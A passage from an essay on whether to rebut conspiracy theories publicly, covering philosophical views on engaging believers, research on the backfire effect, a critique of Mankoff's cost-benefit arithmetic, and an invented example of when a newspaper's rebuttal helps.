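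*Toxic Conspiracy Theories as Epistemically Illuminating Falsehoods* (Buzaglo, 2025) explains Basham's idea of a "toxic truth", one that would destroy public trust in government if it came out. Basham argues that institutions might stay silent about such a truth because editors and police officers who value social order would prefer not to look for it, even if nobody ordered them not to. The worst conspiracies would then be the most likely to stay hidden.

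If Basham is right, silence about an enormous plot is weaker evidence against it than most people suppose, but it is still not evidence for the plot. Newspapers also published the Watergate story, even though it was toxic enough to end a presidency.

### Talking to one believer

McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs*, mostly considers talking about a theory with a friend, which is different from answering it in public. She defines a fringe belief as one that is false and that evidence available to the believer shows to be false, such as belief in a flat Earth or the QAnon cabal. Her advice therefore assumes that a good answer already exists, and it does not cover a new allegation that nobody has checked.

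She gives several reasons to engage. False beliefs spread between people, so everyone has some responsibility for what their friends and neighbours believe. Conspiracy theories may also meet a need for control or company, and a conversation may reveal a better way of meeting it. Writing somebody off is also disrespectful.

McCormick does not think people always have to engage with conspiracy theories. The philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that people have a duty to answer even crackpot challenges to what they know, and that most citizens are able to. McCormick replies that being able to refute a theory does not make doing so a good use of one's time. She would consider how harmful the belief is, how likely it is to spread, why the person holds it and how close the two people are. A friend who has lost his job and started repeating QAnon slogans deserves much more patience than a politician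 who repeats a fraud claim he does not believe.

She sets two conditions: the intellectual and emotional burden must not be too great, and there must be some chance of changing the person's mind. She also notes that private conversations are less likely to make a theory look legitimate, because nobody is watching.

McCormick recommends what the philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls "closed-minded engagement". This means listening carefully and trying to understand how someone came to believe a conspiracy theory, without intending to adopt it. Teachers do something similar when they ask first-year students to explain a view of free will.

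Fantl thinks the method tends to be deceptive. One of his examples is the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to change attitudes by asking friendly questions. A member called Walters talks to Jeff, a man with racist beliefs, without revealing any disagreement or the purpose of the questions. People normally ask each other for reasons because they want to work something out together, so Jeff may well think that Walters is open to persuasion. In Fantl's view, Walters must either mislead Jeff or admit to having a closed mind, which would probably put Jeff on the defensive.

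McCormick answers that leaving something unsaid is not deception. She compares fringe beliefs with misplaced anger. Telling an angry friend exactly what one thinks of her anger seldom calms her down, and asking about her day instead is not dishonest. Looking for causes instead of reasons is not always disrespectful either. If the friend snaps at people whenever she is hungry, offering her lunch may show more understanding than arguing with her.

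This argument justifies staying silent, but not giving a false impression. If Jeff asks Walters, "Do you think I might be right?", an evasive answer would be deceptive. An honest answer may also do less damage than Fantl fears. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, warning people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much their minds changed. But those participants were talking to a machine, and may not have cared whether it looked down on them.

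### Do rebuttals backfire?

Many people have avoided rebutting false claims for fear of strengthening them. Much of this fear goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In one experiment, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim. Researchers called this the backfire effect.

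Later studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), a review by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer, concluded that the effect is not robust and called for more reliable measures. Nyhan now agrees that it is rare. In a 2021 article he argued that corrections do make people more accurate, but false political beliefs survive because the improvement often fades or because politicians and the media counteract it by repeating the claim.

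A rebuttal could also spread a claim to people who had never heard it. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in three experiments with about 1,700 people, published in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). Some participants read corrections of false claims that were new to them, and others saw neither the claims nor the corrections. A week later, those who had read the corrections were on the whole no more likely to believe the claims than those who had not.

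These results favour answering, but participants in experiments usually read the whole correction, while someone scrolling through headlines may notice only the claim. The experiments also measured belief in the claim the researchers corrected, so they do not show whether a respectful rebuttal makes people more open to the next conspiracy theory.

Mockery may work too, despite Alexander's experience. Mankoff's political science dissertation, *Identifying and Filling Gaps in the Conspiracy Theory Literature* (2022), cites a 2016 study by Gábor Orosz and colleagues in which both rational arguments and ridicule reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Ridicule may still do more harm than good if people who drop one theory come away resenting experts. It may also spread less widely. Mankoff trained a program to estimate which of about a million tweets stigmatised the conspiracy theories they mentioned,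 and those it flagged tended to get fewer retweets.

Mankoff also cites censorship studies in which restricting access to information made people more interested in it. A rebuttal doesn't restrict access, so those studies give no reason to expect it to have the same effect.

### Is ignoring a theory more dangerous than discussing it?

Mankoff's dissertation goes further and concludes that ignoring most conspiracy theories is more dangerous than having large numbers of people consider them seriously. It starts from 16 features that scholars have linked with false or harmful theories, and keeps eight:

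- The theory links a great many apparently unrelated events.
- Its predictions keep failing, or evidence keeps going against it.
- Its claims are extremely strange, such as that reptiles secretly rule the world.
- It is persuasive, for instance because believers can explain away any objection.
- It distracts people from problems they could do more about.
- It leads people to reject sound medical advice.
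- It needs a very large number of conspirators.
- It accuses a marginalised group.

Mankoff applied these criteria to six claims about Covid vaccines, QAnon and the 2020 US election. Each claim looked dangerous on at least two criteria, so the case for discussing the claims depends on how these dangers compare with the harm of missing a real plot. Mankoff compared the two using invented units of harm, and acknowledges that the numbers are not based on evidence.

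In the QAnon example, widespread discussion of a claim about child abuse by leading Democrats does 1 unit of harm, while the abuse would do 1,000 units if the claim were true. Mankoff concludes that suppressing the claim does more harm than good if its probability is above 1 in 1,000. This assumes that discussion would prevent all the harm. If it had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the threshold would rise to 1 in 10.

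The election example contains a mistake. Mankoff supposes that 1 per cent of elections are stolen, that open discussion always exposes the theft, and that censorship always hides it. Open discussion also has a 90 per cent chance of causing unrest that costs 10 units, an average cost of 9. The text gives the harm of a stolen election as 100 units, but the calculation uses 1,000:

| Harm of a stolen election | Average cost of censorship | Average cost of open discussion |
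| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, as in the calculation | 10 | 9 |
| 100, as in the text | 1 | 9 |

With the figure in the text, censorship comes out much better, so the example supports the opposite conclusion.

Mankoff's six claims cannot show what is true of most conspiracy theories, because he chose ones that social media companies would probably remove but that, on his reading of the scholarship, they should leave alone. He also compares discussion with censorship rather than with ignoring a theory. A newspaper that ignores a rumour does not stop anyone else from discussing it. Mankoff is right, however, that a platform or newspaper should count the harm of suppressing a true theory as well as the harm of spreading a false one.

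### When to answer and when to stay silent

The effect of rebutting a theory in public depends heavily on how far it has already spread. As an invented example, suppose a newspaper has 100,000 readers, and 1 in 10 of those who have heard of a theory believe it. The newspaper publishes a rebuttal that persuades 1 in 5 of these believers to give the theory up, but leads 1 in 200 of the readers who had never heard of it to believe it.

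| Readers who had already heard of the theory | Believers persuaded | New believers | Change in believers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20 | 495 | +475 |
| 20% | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 200 | −1,000 |

With these numbers, the newspaper should stay silent unless at least a fifth of its readers know the theory. Ecker and colleagues' results suggest that 1 in 200 is too high an estimate of how many new readers would come to believe it. At 1 in 1,000, the article would be worth publishing once about 5 per cent of readers knew the theory. Even a harmless rebuttal achieves little when hardly anyone has heard of the claim, and Mankoff accepts that a theory with very few believers can do little damage. Kavanagh's advice is therefore suited to an obscure theory and Alexander's to one that senators are repeating on television.

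A reply can address a specific audience instead of the average reader. A moderator can answer an obscure theory inside the forum where it is spreading, because everyone there already knows it. A friend can do the same over dinner. Someone who promotes a theory for money or votes is unlikely to change his mind, so a reply to him should be aimed at the people listening. Who replies also matters, because a health minister who debates a blogger makes the blogger look important, while another blogger can make the same points without that effect.

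An answer has to deal with whatever made the theory convincing. For ivermectin, that meant explaining how about thirty favourable studies could be wrong. If nobody can explain the puzzling evidence yet, a confident dismissal may not last. In September 2020 the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the Covid virus came from a laboratory. It withdrew the article months later because by then more experts disputed the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. According to Mankoff, it then described the claim as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", which would have been safer in the first place.

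The council in the earlier example could follow the same rule if the rumour about the builder had spread across town before the accountant finished. It could say that the accountant was examining the payments and when he would report, but it could not yet say that the rumour was false.
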